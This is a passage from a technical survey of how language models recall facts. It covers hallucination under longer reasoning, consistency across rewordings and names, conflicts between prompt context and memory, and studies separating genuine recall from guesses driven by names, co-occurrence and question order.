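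Most of the gain came from answers that the models could already produce occasionally. One or two attempts after training often matched 16 or 32 attempts before it, and the gap between the trained and untrained models had mostly closed by 256 attempts. Among questions the models first got wrong, training corrected about 52% of those they had answered correctly in 9 to 16 of 128 samples, but only 6% to 13% of those they had not answered correctly in any sample. Some of these last corrections may be better guesses, since training on trivia can also teach a model which kinds of answer are common.

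### Why other studies found more hallucination

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that reasoning models hallucinate more. These studies compared different models than the experiments above did, and they defined errors differently.

Accuracy and hallucination can both rise if a model declines fewer questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested reasoning models on SimpleQA with thinking on and off, and told them to answer only when sure.

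| Model | Thinking | Right | False | Declined | Right among those attempted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Off | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | On | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 10% |

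With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave many more right answers and many more false ones, because it attempted more questions and got about the same share of its attempts right. Pass@k would reflect only the increase in right answers.

The main experiments compared short thinking with long thinking, and most of the 14 models gained little or no accuracy from thinking longer. GPT-OSS 20B's rate of false answers on SimpleQA was 25 percentage points higher at high effort than at low effort, and 95% of the new false answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. In one case, its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of that year, using support it had invented.

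Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the plateau. Without search, a model's thinking draws only on its weights and the question, so it can make better use of the information already there but can't add any that the weights lack about a fact. This is consistent with thinking helping when a model has encoded a fact but can't easily recall it, and with longer thinking helping little once the model has recalled it.

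Other studies compare separately trained models, so their results combine the effects of post-training and thinking. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found more hallucination after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect depended on the training method. DeepSeek R1, which had both kinds of training, scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, against 23.8% for DeepSeek V3. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained only to imitate R1's reasoning fell from 63.2% to 47.2% on TriviaQA. Qwen3-32B, the only model tested both with and without thinking, scored higher on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA when thinking was enabled.

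The results differ again for long answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, split long answers into separate claims and checked each one with web searches, which supported 44.7% of R1's claims and 55.0% of V3's. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to think and rewarded it for supported claims and relevant answers, the supported share rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. So thinking doesn't have to make long answers less accurate, but training aimed at mathematics and code may do so.

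Even within one model, thinking can replace right answers with wrong ones. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that thinking corrected 11.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers on TriviaQA and made 7.5% wrong that had been right. Some of these changes would also occur if the model answered twice in the same mode, either with thinking or without it.

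Testing models on things that don't exist rules out any benefit from better recall. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) asked models about invented events such as the "Battle for Wagner" and counted any answer other than abstention as a hallucination. When asked where such events took place, GPT-OSS 20B answered 80% of the time at low reasoning effort and 68% at medium effort, excluding runs that reached the length limit before giving an answer. Of two models that do not reason before answering, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 4% of the time, while Gemma 3 12B answered 85% of the time.

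## Does the answer survive a change of name, wording or context?

A language model's answer can change when a user rewords the question, uses another name for its subject or puts other text in front of it, and a user who asks only once cannot notice the change.

### Different wordings

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues built ParaRel, which contains 328 sentence patterns that express 38 relations. For example, "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" should both lead to Showtime. They tested BERT and similar models from around 2019, which fill in a missing word, and restricted their answers to the possible ones for each relation. They measured consistency as the share of pairs of patterns that produced the same answer, right or wrong.

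The larger version of BERT was consistent for 61% of pairs. It gave the right answer for 48% of the facts with the standard pattern, 66% with at least one pattern, and 30% with every pattern. Estimates of how much the model knew could therefore differ by more than a factor of two, depending on how many patterns had to produce the right answer.

A trivial method that always gives the most common answer for a relation was 100% consistent but only 23% accurate. Consistency alone is therefore poor evidence of recall, although BERT was more consistent on facts it got right at least once (65%) than on the others (48%).

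Hagström, Saynova and colleagues found in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* that larger models and models that could look up documents were both less inconsistent. In their example of inconsistency, a model generates one sentence in which the painter Anne Redpath passed away in Edinburgh and another in which her life ended in London.

Youssef, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *The Queen of England is not England's Queen*, tested whether a model can recover the original subject from its own answer. If a model outputs Berlin as the capital of Malta, they then ask it which country has Berlin as its capital, and "Malta" counts as coherent. The best model was coherent 17% of the time. T5-base, a small Google model, scored from 7% with the worst wording for each relation to 32% with the best. Adding a Wikipedia paragraph that stated the fact raised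 its score with the standard wording from 10% to 50%.

These low scores are partly due to the reversal curse and partly due to the design of the test. Many things are located in Bern, so a model that goes from a university to the city has no obvious way to get back to that university from the city alone. The researchers excluded other correct answers that appeared in their dataset, but they could not exclude every other correct answer.

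### Different names

Researchers can also keep a question's wording and change only the name. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) took alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on The New York Times. Their dataset, RedirectQA, has 14,672 facts of 16 kinds, such as occupations and birthplaces, and 15,888 pairs of a standard name and an alternative one. They tested one commercial model, GPT-4o mini, and 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

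| Type of alternative name | Example | Pairs | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other names and abbreviations | Stevland Hardaway Judkins (Stevie Wonder) | 8,667 | Lowest |
| Common errors | Christian Ronaldo (Cristiano Ronaldo) | 2,884 | Usually in between |
| Spelling variants | Nicolas Sarközy (Nicolas Sarkozy) | 4,928 | Highest |

Some pairs belong to more than one type. Models had particular trouble with initials such as "NYT" and less with long versions of a name. Larger models were often more consistent, but none was perfectly consistent.

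The effect is clearest in a pilot study that tested Pythia-12B, an open research model, on an older set of questions called PopQA. Using the alternative name changed whether the answer was right in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. This figure overstates the model's stability, because the model was wrong under both names in 6,775 pairs, which count as unchanged. Of the 7,106 questions it got right with the standard name, it got 2,821, or 40%, wrong with the alternative one. Only 608 answers changed from wrong to right.

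Pythia-12B correctly described David Guetta as a DJ, but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Conversely, it said that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly answered soccer when the question used Pepillo II, the name he was known by. Both wrong answers look like guesses about an unfamiliar person.

Some of these errors come from ambiguous names rather than failures of recall. More than 1,300 of the alternative names are surnames or given names on their own. Nishida and colleagues removed names that exactly matched another entry in Wikidata, the database from which they took the facts, but a surname that passed this filter can still fit several people.

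To test whether models store each fact separately for each name, the researchers counted how often names appeared in the training text of models whose training text is public. Accuracy on questions that used the standard name rose with total mentions of the person or thing under any name, even when the frequency of the standard name was held constant. In Pythia-12B this correlation was 0.15, while the frequency of the standard name added nothing once the total was held constant (−0.01). Text that uses one name therefore seems to help with questions that use another, which suggests that the names share at least some stored knowledge. The correlations are small, though, so frequency leaves most of the differences in accuracy unexplained.

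Unlike rewording the question, changing the name can also expose a guess based on the name itself. A model could guess that Edson Arantes do Nascimento was born in Brazil because the name is Portuguese, but "Pelé" is much less of a clue. A correct answer is better evidence of recall when the question uses the less revealing name.

### Facts inside an everyday situation

People often need a fact while talking about something else. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Liu, Xiong and Schütze, 2026) compares direct questions with short scenarios. In one scenario, Alex arrives in Germany and heads for the country's political capital, and the model has to name the city. The paper tests nine open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 1,742 facts in five languages.

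The scenarios generally lowered accuracy, most of all for capitals, headquarters and native languages. Accuracy on questions about continents hardly changed, perhaps because there are so few to choose from. In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models lost less accuracy. Giving the person in the scenario an invented name rather than a real one made no consistent difference.

Some of the loss may come from the scoring, which counted a response as correct only if it began with the answer. A model that wrote "Alex goes to Berlin" would have been marked wrong, and a question about Alex is more likely to get that kind of reply than a direct question is. The models saw three examples first, which should have limited this problem.

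### Context that contradicts memory

The text before a question can also contain a different answer. Fouilhé and colleagues put "The capital of Poland is London" before the question "What is the capital of Poland?", so a model can answer Warsaw from memory or London from the context. Their main test paired 218 countries with wrong capitals in 47,299 prompts, and they also tested five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book. The 31 models were all open and had at most 32 billion parameters.

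Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of such answers. This is partly because small models often have not memorised the answer. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the authors even without a false statement. Capitals are a better test because all but the smallest models can name most of them, and the correlation for capitals was 0.48.

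Models also tended to give the memorised capital more often for countries that people write about a lot. Pythia-12B gave it in 11% of prompts about the least-mentioned tenth of countries and 75% of prompts about the most-mentioned tenth. This pattern was clear in 17 of the 31 models but absent from Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rarely mentioned capitals firmly. A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it gave the memorised capital in at most 2.4% of prompts for any group of countries, so the rate could barely vary between groups.

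On average, post-training lowered the share of memorised answers by 13 percentage points in Qwen3 but raised it by 21 points in the Instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral 3. In the Reasoning versions of Ministral 3, it lowered the share by 5 points. The researchers gave every model plain text, without the chat format that post-trained models normally receive, and allowed only ten tokens for the answer, so the post-trained models may behave differently in ordinary use.

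Even irrelevant text could change how often a model followed a false statement in its prompt. Putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the rate from 29% to 93% for Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by 39 percentage points for the smallest base version of Ministral 3. A fluent passage that elaborated on the false statement raised the rate for all 31 models, by a median of 19 points.

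The wording of the question had the largest effect. After the same false statement, Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital 0% of the time in the question-and-answer format and 95% when it had to continue "Of course, the capital of Poland is". This 95-point gap is the largest Fouilhé and colleagues found when testing five wordings on all 31 models. Their abstract gives 80 points, which matches a separate test on the Pythia models alone. One plausible reason is that a statement followed by a question looks like a reading exercise, in which the text supplies the answer, while "of course" usually introduces common knowledge.

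Some of the smallest models were probably just copying the city from the statement. When the statement said that the capital of Poland is *not* London, Pythia-12B chose the wrong city on 9% of prompts, down from 51%. The 160-million-parameter version chose the wrong city about 96% of the time either way.

### Which source should win?

A model is sometimes right to follow the context, because facts change. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before that match should accept a document that reports the result. But a model that always follows the context will also repeat its errors, and anyone who can insert text into the prompt can mislead it.

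A simple calculation shows why no fixed preference works. Suppose a model's memory is right with probability m and a document is right with probability d, independently of each other. If they disagree and one of them is right, the probability that it is the memory is:

m(1 − d) / [m(1 − d) + d(1 − m)]

Even if a document is right 90% of the time, whether the model should follow it over its own memory depends on m, the probability that its memory is right. For the capital of Poland, m might be 0.99, so memory is right in about 92% of such disagreements and the model should reject the document. For the current world champions, m might be only 0.3, so memory is right in about 5% of them and the model should follow the document.

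The user's instructions matter too, since someone who asks what a document says wants the document's answer even if it is false. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested the effect of instructions on five models with 450 questions, mostly about creative works. When a false sentence preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. These rates fell to 85% and 84% when the models had first given their own answer. An instruction to use only the document brought the rate close to 100% for all five models. An instruction to use their own knowledge lowered it, but they still followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

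The models kept their original answers more often when the subject was famous. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence for 85% of the obscure subjects and 54% of the famous ones. Some of the original answers may have been wrong, which would make it more reasonable to give them up.

Jeripity Venkata also uses these distinctions to explain why earlier studies disagreed. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages and found that models kept their memorised answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support a false answer, and models gave that answer about 96% of the time. A passage with a swapped name is less convincing because it still contains details that fit the original name. This explanation is consistent with the effect of fluent passages in the experiments on capitals, though changes in the models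 between the two studies could also explain some of the gap.

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models on false documents about health, psychology and economics, and on two older sets of conflicts. They used only questions that all the models answered correctly at least 80% of the time, so the models knew the facts that the documents contradicted. In multiple-choice tests, the models usually adopted the false answer, except in one of the older sets, whose claims were often plainly absurd. Only about a third of the responses mentioned any conflict.

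Failing to mention the conflict is harder to defend than the choice of answer. A model often can't determine whether a document is a correction or a mistake, but it can point out that the document disagrees with what it learned. Gemini and the two open models noted the conflict more often in their thinking than in the answer the user would see. When Luo and colleagues gave the models realistic writing tasks based on such documents, the share of responses that flagged a conflict fell from nearly all for the least plausible documents to about a quarter for the most plausible. Users are also least likely to spot the plausible errors. The models rated the plausibility themselves, however, and experts might rate it differently.

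### Why rewording made no difference on Wikipedia facts

Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between two wordings of their questions about Wikipedia facts. Their rewording was mild, which is probably the main reason their result differs from the 95-point swing. For example, they changed "three former members of Friends Again" to "the three guys from Friends Again", and both versions are ordinary questions with the same names and clues. RedirectQA changes the name itself, and the large swing came from replacing a question with an unfinished sentence.

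The questions also contained no false statements. When a prompt supplies a rival answer, a small change in wording can switch the model from one answer to the other or suggest which source the user wants it to use. Without one, wording can only make the fact easier or harder to recall.

Differences between the models explain less. Most of the models Calderon and colleagues tested were much stronger than BERT, which probably helped. But they also found no significant difference for Gemma 3 1B, which is far smaller than Qwen3-14B, though it recalled so few facts that a difference would have been hard to detect.

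Their result also does not rule out a modest effect. With 2,150 facts and a strict correction for 104 tests, a difference of less than about 4 to 6 points in a single model would probably not have counted as significant, if the tests treated the two wordings as separate samples.

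## When is a right answer recall, and when is it a guess?

Researchers have argued about recall and guessing since 2019, when Petroni and colleagues used their LAMA probe to retrieve facts from BERT. The scores suggested that a language model might serve in place of a database. Over the next two years, other groups showed that guessing could produce much of the same result.

### The scores that started the argument

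In LAMA, a model fills the blank in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___" by ranking about 21,000 single-token words, and it scores a point if it ranks the right one first. The main set has 34,039 facts covering 41 Wikidata relations. BERT-large, the best model, got 32.3% of them right. A conventional system that extracted facts from sentences known to state them, with help in matching names, got 33.8%. On smaller sets, BERT-large got 16.1% of birthplaces right, 1.4% of birth dates, and 17.4% of 305 questions rewritten from a reading test.

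Petroni and colleagues also calculated the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer for each relation, whatever the subject.

| Kind of relation | Example | BERT-large | Most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One subject per answer | Capital of | 74.5% | 1.8% |
| Many subjects share an answer | Place of birth | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Many subjects, many answers each | Shares a border with | 24.3% | 22.0% |
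| All 41 relations | | 32.3% | 22.0% |

The comparison is a little unfair to BERT, because the most common answers come from the test set. Even so, BERT's score on capitals is far better evidence of recall than its overall score. It must have learned something about individual places to get three-quarters of the capitals right. On borders and similar relations, it did only about two points better than a method that ignores the subject. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have picked up which words appear together without understanding the sentences that state the facts.

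### Guesses from the name and from the sentence

A model can guess a right answer from the subject's name. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, asked BERT for the native languages of French-speaking actors. It correctly answered French for Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez. A test that included only Marais would have overstated BERT's knowledge.

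The researchers used two filters to remove LAMA questions whose answers could be guessed from a name. The first removed questions whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___", which made up 12% of the total. For questions about people, the second filter prompted BERT for the language, city or country in which each part of the person's name is common, and removed the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three. The remaining questions were not simply harder, since a version of BERT that received a vector built from Wikipedia's text and links in place of the name scored less than one point lower on them than on the full set.

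The rest of the sentence can suggest an answer too. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) hid the subject and had BERT fill the second blank in "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, the resulting probabilities had a correlation above 0.6 with those BERT gave when the subjects were included. The researchers then built a second set of questions, WIKI-UNI, with the same relations but with every answer equally common. BERT's five most frequent answers to each relation still made up 52% of its output, although the five most common right answers covered only 8% of the questions.

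A prompt can therefore score well by biasing the model towards the right mix of answers, even if it describes the wrong relation. When Cao and colleagues tested BERT on where people had worked, "x used to work in y" scored 11% and "x was born in y" scored 40%.

By then, other researchers had begun to train the prompts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the words around the subject with vectors and trained them on 800 other facts about the same relation. This raised the LAMA score of BERT-base, the smaller version, from 31.1% to 48.6%. It looked as if BERT had stored far more facts than plain-sentence prompts could retrieve.

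But the prompts had learned from the training facts as well. The same method got some answers right from a network with random weights, which contains no facts at all. A simple classifier that only counted words in the training facts got 24.6% on LAMA. It had learned, for example, that an organisation with "football" in its name usually belongs to FIFA. Antarctica is the right answer to 72% of LAMA's questions about continents, and with the trained prompt BERT placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica. (With the plain prompt BERT answered "Wales", which is true but counts as wrong because LAMA expects a continent.)

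Zhong and colleagues therefore set aside every fact that the word-counting classifier could predict. They also set aside those that BERT could learn to predict from the training facts when starting with some or all of its weights reset to random values. This removed 10,546 facts and left 23,493 hard ones.

| Control | Model and prompt | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove revealing names | BERT-large, plain | 30.6% | 23.0% |
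| Make every answer equally common | BERT-large, plain | 30.4% | 16.5% |
| Remove facts predictable from other facts | BERT-base, plain | 31.1% | 24.3% |
| Remove facts predictable from other facts | BERT-base, trained | 48.6% | 33.0% |

Between 54% and 78% of each score survived, but the surviving score doesn't measure exactly what share of the facts BERT recalled. It could be too low, because a filter removes every question a model could have guessed, including some whose answers BERT did recall, or too high, because the remaining questions may allow other kinds of guesses. Trained prompts also raised the score on the hard facts from 24.3% to 33.0%, so they probably helped BERT recall some facts as well as teaching it new patterns.

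Part of the steepest fall in the table has nothing to do with guessing. WIKI-UNI's answers are evenly spread, so more of them are obscure and harder to recall. A method that gives one fixed answer per relation would score 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, compared with 22% on LAMA. BERT's lead over such a method was about 15 points on WIKI-UNI and 8 points on LAMA. Its lower score is therefore better evidence that it had learned about individual subjects, though some of that lead could still come from the subjects' names.

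### The pull of co-occurrence

A model can also guess by choosing the word that appears most often with the subject. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, looked for this in GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The models' training text, the Pile, is public, so Kang and Choi could count how many of its documents contain both a given subject and a given answer. To save computation, they counted the two words as appearing together anywhere in the same document, even pages apart.

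These counts predict the facts surprisingly well. When candidates are limited to words that answer the same relation elsewhere in LAMA, choosing the one that appears with the subject in the most documents gives the right answer about 60% of the time. GPT-J, the largest of the four models, did no better when limited to the same candidates.

The models' errors reveal more about guessing than their right answers do. GPT-J gave London as the birthplace of Tim Mitchell, who was born in Detroit. His name appears with London in 246 documents and with Detroit in 19. GPT-J also named Google rather than Nokia as the owner of Bell Labs, which appears with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744. In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one did. This kind of guessing doesn't explain the other 62%.

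The 38% is an average over very different cases. The rate was 0% where the right answer was the word that appears most often with the subject, and 95% where the right answer appears with it least often. Kang and Choi read this as a sign that co-occurrence overrides rare facts. But some of the rise is arithmetic, and would occur even if a model picked its wrong answers at random. No wrong answer can appear with the subject more often than the most frequent word does, while almost any plausible wrong answer will appear more often than a word that is rarely found with the subject.

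Larger models got more facts right, but models of every size tested were less accurate on facts whose subject and answer rarely appear together. The same was true of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though their training data is unknown and the researchers used the Pile as a stand-in. Fine-tuning on 70% of the facts raised accuracy on the rest but didn't remove the pattern. When Kang and Choi fine-tuned models only on facts with low co-occurrence, the models memorised those facts but became no better at recalling other such facts.

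This pattern in accuracy is weak evidence of guessing, because recall would produce it as well. Every document that states a fact contains both the subject and the answer, so a high count also means that the model had more chances to learn the fact. Ideally, researchers would change the counts, train the model again and see whether its answers changed. That is very expensive, so Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated the effect from existing models with a standard formula from causal inference:

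P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over all values z

Here Y is the event that the model gives a certain answer, X is whether that answer is the word that appears most often with the subject, and Z is the number of times the subject and answer appear together. The notation do(X) means setting X by intervention rather than observing it. The formula compares only pairs with the same count, then averages over the counts.

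Suppose half of the pairs have a low count and half have a high count. At the low count, the model gives the answer 10% of the time if it is the subject's most frequent companion and 4% if it isn't. At the high count, the figures are 50% and 40%. The estimated effect is ½ × 6 + ½ × 10 = 8 percentage points. A raw comparison would show a larger gap, because the most frequent companions also tend to have high counts.

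Elazar and colleagues found that co-occurrence had significant effects on answers in the 32 BERT-style models they tested. So did two other shortcuts, repeating the word that completed the exact sentence in training and choosing the word that most often follows the phrase regardless of the subject. The estimates depend on the researchers' causal assumptions, but they are stronger evidence that co-occurrence drives answers than a correlation alone.

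Elazar and colleagues consider some of these guesses reasonable. A model whose training data doesn't include Enrico Fermi's birthplace can sensibly guess an Italian city from his name. But their test facts came from a database based on Wikipedia, which was in the models' training data, so a model that guessed had failed to use information it was trained on.

It is less clear how far this applies to stronger models. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) tested models on the identifiers of catalogued concepts. When Pythia-12B and Gemini 1.5 Flash were wrong, they leaned towards concepts that are common on the web, but GPT-4 did not. How common an answer is overall is a cruder cue than how often it appears with the subject. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can count how often subject and answer appear together in the training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining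 Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) tried to estimate such counts from the models themselves. The estimates were fairly good for how often an answer appears, but barely beat a simple baseline for how often it appears with the subject.

### Teaching a fact without the co-occurrence

Fine-tuning experiments can distinguish learning an association from learning a fact because researchers write the training text. Zhang and colleagues found that direct statements about invented capitals taught models mainly an association in the middle layers, while text that only implied the facts taught usable knowledge in the lowest third of the layers.

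After training on the direct statements, Llama 3 70B scored lower on multiple-choice questions about them (42.5%) than the 8-billion-parameter version (58.2%). The comparison between sizes is rough because the larger model was trained with a method that changes fewer weights.

The obvious remedy is to rewrite training text so that it implies facts instead of stating them, but Zhang and colleagues also proposed one that works with ordinary text. Once an association predicts the training text perfectly, the loss stops falling, and the model has no training signal left for learning the fact behind it. So they trained the model as usual, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their earlier values, and trained it on the same text again. The reset removes most of the association but keeps whatever the lower layers have learned. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, including a test on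 real facts recently added to Wikipedia.

| Training | Multiple choice, invented facts | Combining invented facts | Combining real facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct statements | 58.2% | 38.8% | 61.3% |
| Direct statements, lowest third of layers only | 51.2% | 40.5% | 59.6% |
| Direct statements, with reset | 71.3% | 51.2% | 66.2% |
| Indirect statements | 98.8% | 92.5% | 74.6% |

Training only the lowest layers from the start didn't help, probably because the association then forms in those layers. The reset recovered about a third of the difference between direct and indirect text on multiple-choice questions, and a little more on real facts.

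Part of the advantage of indirect text may come from its format, since each passage lists several cities and then points to one of them, much like a multiple-choice question. The format explains less of the gain on combined facts. Zhang and colleagues tested both remedies only in fine-tuning, and rewriting the trillions of words used in pretraining would be much harder than rewriting a few templates.

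### Sorting answers by how the model reached them

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) combined the earlier controls into PRISM, a procedure for sorting a model's completions into four categories. A completion counts as guesswork if the model's confidence in it is low, and as heuristics if confidence is high but the model relies on a cue such as a name. It counts as exact recall if confidence is high, the answer is correct and the model doesn't rely on such cues. The fourth category is ordinary sentences that don't state a fact. They applied PRISM to GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and to two Llama 2 models from 2023, with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

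For example, GPT-2 XL completes "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" with "Singapore". The procedure checks this answer as follows:

1. **Type.** Singapore is a country, so the completion states a fact.
2. **Confidence.** Singapore is among the model's top three answers in all seven wordings of the question. The minimum is five, and an answer that appears in only one wording counts as guesswork.
3. **Overlap.** The name "Thomas Ong" doesn't contain the answer.
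4. **Name.** The researchers ask the model in which country the name is common. Singapore is not among its top ten answers.
5. **Prompt.** They replace the name with "He" or "She". Singapore is again not in the top ten.
6. **Fame.** Ong's Wikipedia article has a page-view score of 1,418. The threshold is 1,000, above which the researchers assume that the model has probably memorised the fact.
7. **Truth.** Ong is a citizen of Singapore.

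The completion therefore goes into the exact recall group. This is debatable because Ong is a common surname in Singapore, and a different question about the name might have exposed the link. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters miss some cues. In one case the filters missed, GPT-2 XL gave philosophy as the field of an invented person named Nina Schopenhauer.

The heuristics group uses only invented subjects, since a model can't recall facts about people who don't exist. GPT-2 XL predicted that Hirashima Hideyoshi was a citizen of Japan because of the name, and that Balo Windhair was a citizen of Canada because the sentence suggests Canada even without the name. It also predicted that Olre Hellspirit came from "Hell". The guesswork group uses real but obscure subjects, such as the Berlin record label Sonar Kollektiv, which the model placed in Russia for only one wording of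 the prompt.

The four groups looked different inside the network. In causal tracing, which restores saved internal states one at a time, only exact recall showed a clear peak in the middle feed-forward layers at the end of the subject's name. Guesswork depended more on late layers at the end of the prompt, and no single position stood out for heuristics. Blocking attention from the subject to the end of the prompt reduced the probability of the answer by up to 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesswork, but hardly at all for heuristics. A small classifier given only the tracing results assigned 73% to 78% of completions to the correct group, compared with 25% expected by chance.

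These results also affect earlier studies of how models recall facts, many of which used 1,209 completions that GPT-2 XL gets right and assumed that all of them were recalled. Saynova and colleagues found possible cues in 510 of them and judged only about 478 likely to be exact recall. When they traced a mixture in which only a third of the completions were exact recall, the average still showed the familiar peak in the middle layers. The peak is therefore still a sign of recall, but we can learn little from its presence in an average about how the model reached each answer.

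It is harder to say how much of the difference between the groups comes from recall, because their subjects also differ. The exact recall group contains fairly well-known people and things, while the heuristics group contains names that no model has seen. A network might process familiar names differently from unfamiliar ones, whether or not it then recalls the fact. The result for heuristics is also odd, because a guess from a surname has to use the surname. When the researchers examined name-based guesses separately, blocking the subject lowered their probability only slightly, and they don't explain why. Comparing equally famous people, some with names that suggest the right country and some with names that suggest the wrong one, would separate familiarity from recall.

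## Do models pass over facts they hold in favour of surface cues?

A model that guesses a birthplace from a surname may lack the fact, but a model can also hold the facts it needs and still follow a surface cue. Researchers can look for this by asking which of two rivers is longer and also how long each one is. If a model gives 2,800 km for the Danube and 1,200 km for the Rhine, yet names the Rhine as the longer river, it has made the error despite having the relevant facts.

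Lehmann and colleagues ran this test on ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. All of them did worse on direct comparisons than they would have by using their own numbers.

### Asking for the comparison and for the numbers

The questions covered ten attributes: river length, mountain height, building height, city population, country population, stadium capacity, university enrolment, the atomic number of elements, the hotness of chilli peppers and the social media following of celebrities. For each attribute, the researchers took up to 1,000 of the most-viewed entities in Wikidata. They paired every entity with one partner from the upper half of the range and one from the lower half, so some pairs were close in value and others far apart. Most of these pairs are hardly ever compared on the web, so memorised comparisons should matter little.

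Each pair appeared in 12 prompts. Three wordings asked for the larger entity and three for the smaller one, all in both orders. The researchers also asked for each number in three wordings and kept the answer in which the model was most confident. The models came from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with thinking turned off. They received three scores:

- **Pairwise accuracy** is the share of direct comparisons that are right.
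- **Numerical accuracy** is the share of pairs that the model's own numbers put in the right order.
- **Internal consistency** is the share of direct comparisons that agree with the model's own numbers.

Numerical accuracy was well above pairwise accuracy throughout. The smallest models were barely better than chance at direct comparisons. Pairwise accuracy rose with model size, but numerical accuracy did not always rise. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B ordered pairs more accurately by their numbers than some much larger models did, but were less accurate than those models on direct comparisons.

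The scoring slightly favours the models' numerical answers. When a response contained several numbers, the researchers used the one closest to the truth. They also excluded any pair for which a model gave no usable answer, which removed 11% of Llama 3 8B's answers on average and 48% for one attribute. The model probably knew the remaining pairs better. These exclusions mostly weaken the comparison between models of different sizes. The gap between the two scores within each model is more reliable because both scores use the same pairs.

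### Separating three cues from knowledge

Lehmann and colleagues suspected three surface cues: the order in which the question names the two entities, their popularity (measured by page views), and co-occurrence, which also sways models when they complete single facts. They measured co-occurrence with word embeddings, vectors that place words from similar contexts close together, and checked whether a river's name lay closer to words like "longest" and "deep" or to words like "shortest" and "shallow". By this measure, the Mystic River (113 km) looks longer than the Bega River (256 km).

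Popularity often predicts the right answer. The more popular entity was the larger one in 68% of country pairs and 61% of river pairs, but in only 24% of element pairs, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are more popular than heavy ones.

To separate the cues from knowledge, the researchers described each question by four yes-or-no features: whether the larger entity came first, whether it was the more popular, whether its name lay closer to the "large" words, and whether the pair was in the right order according to the model's own numbers. For each wording, they counted the questions in the rarest of the 16 possible combinations and kept only that many from each combination. In this balanced subset, each cue points to the right answer exactly half the time, regardless of the other cues. For countries, the balancing usually left fewer than 100 of about 4,700 questions.

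They measured the effect of each feature by a risk ratio:

RR = P(right answer | feature present) / P(right answer | feature absent)

A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. If a model is right 66% of the time when a cue points to the right answer and 33% when it points to the wrong one, the ratio is 2. Some models tend to choose the entity named first and others the one named last, so the researchers inverted any ratio below 1 for order.

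| Feature | Risk ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Order | Almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B, and the strongest cue in every model |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Co-occurrence | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own numbers are right | Around 1.5 in the largest models |

For most of the small and mid-sized models, the order of the names mattered more than whether their own numbers were right.

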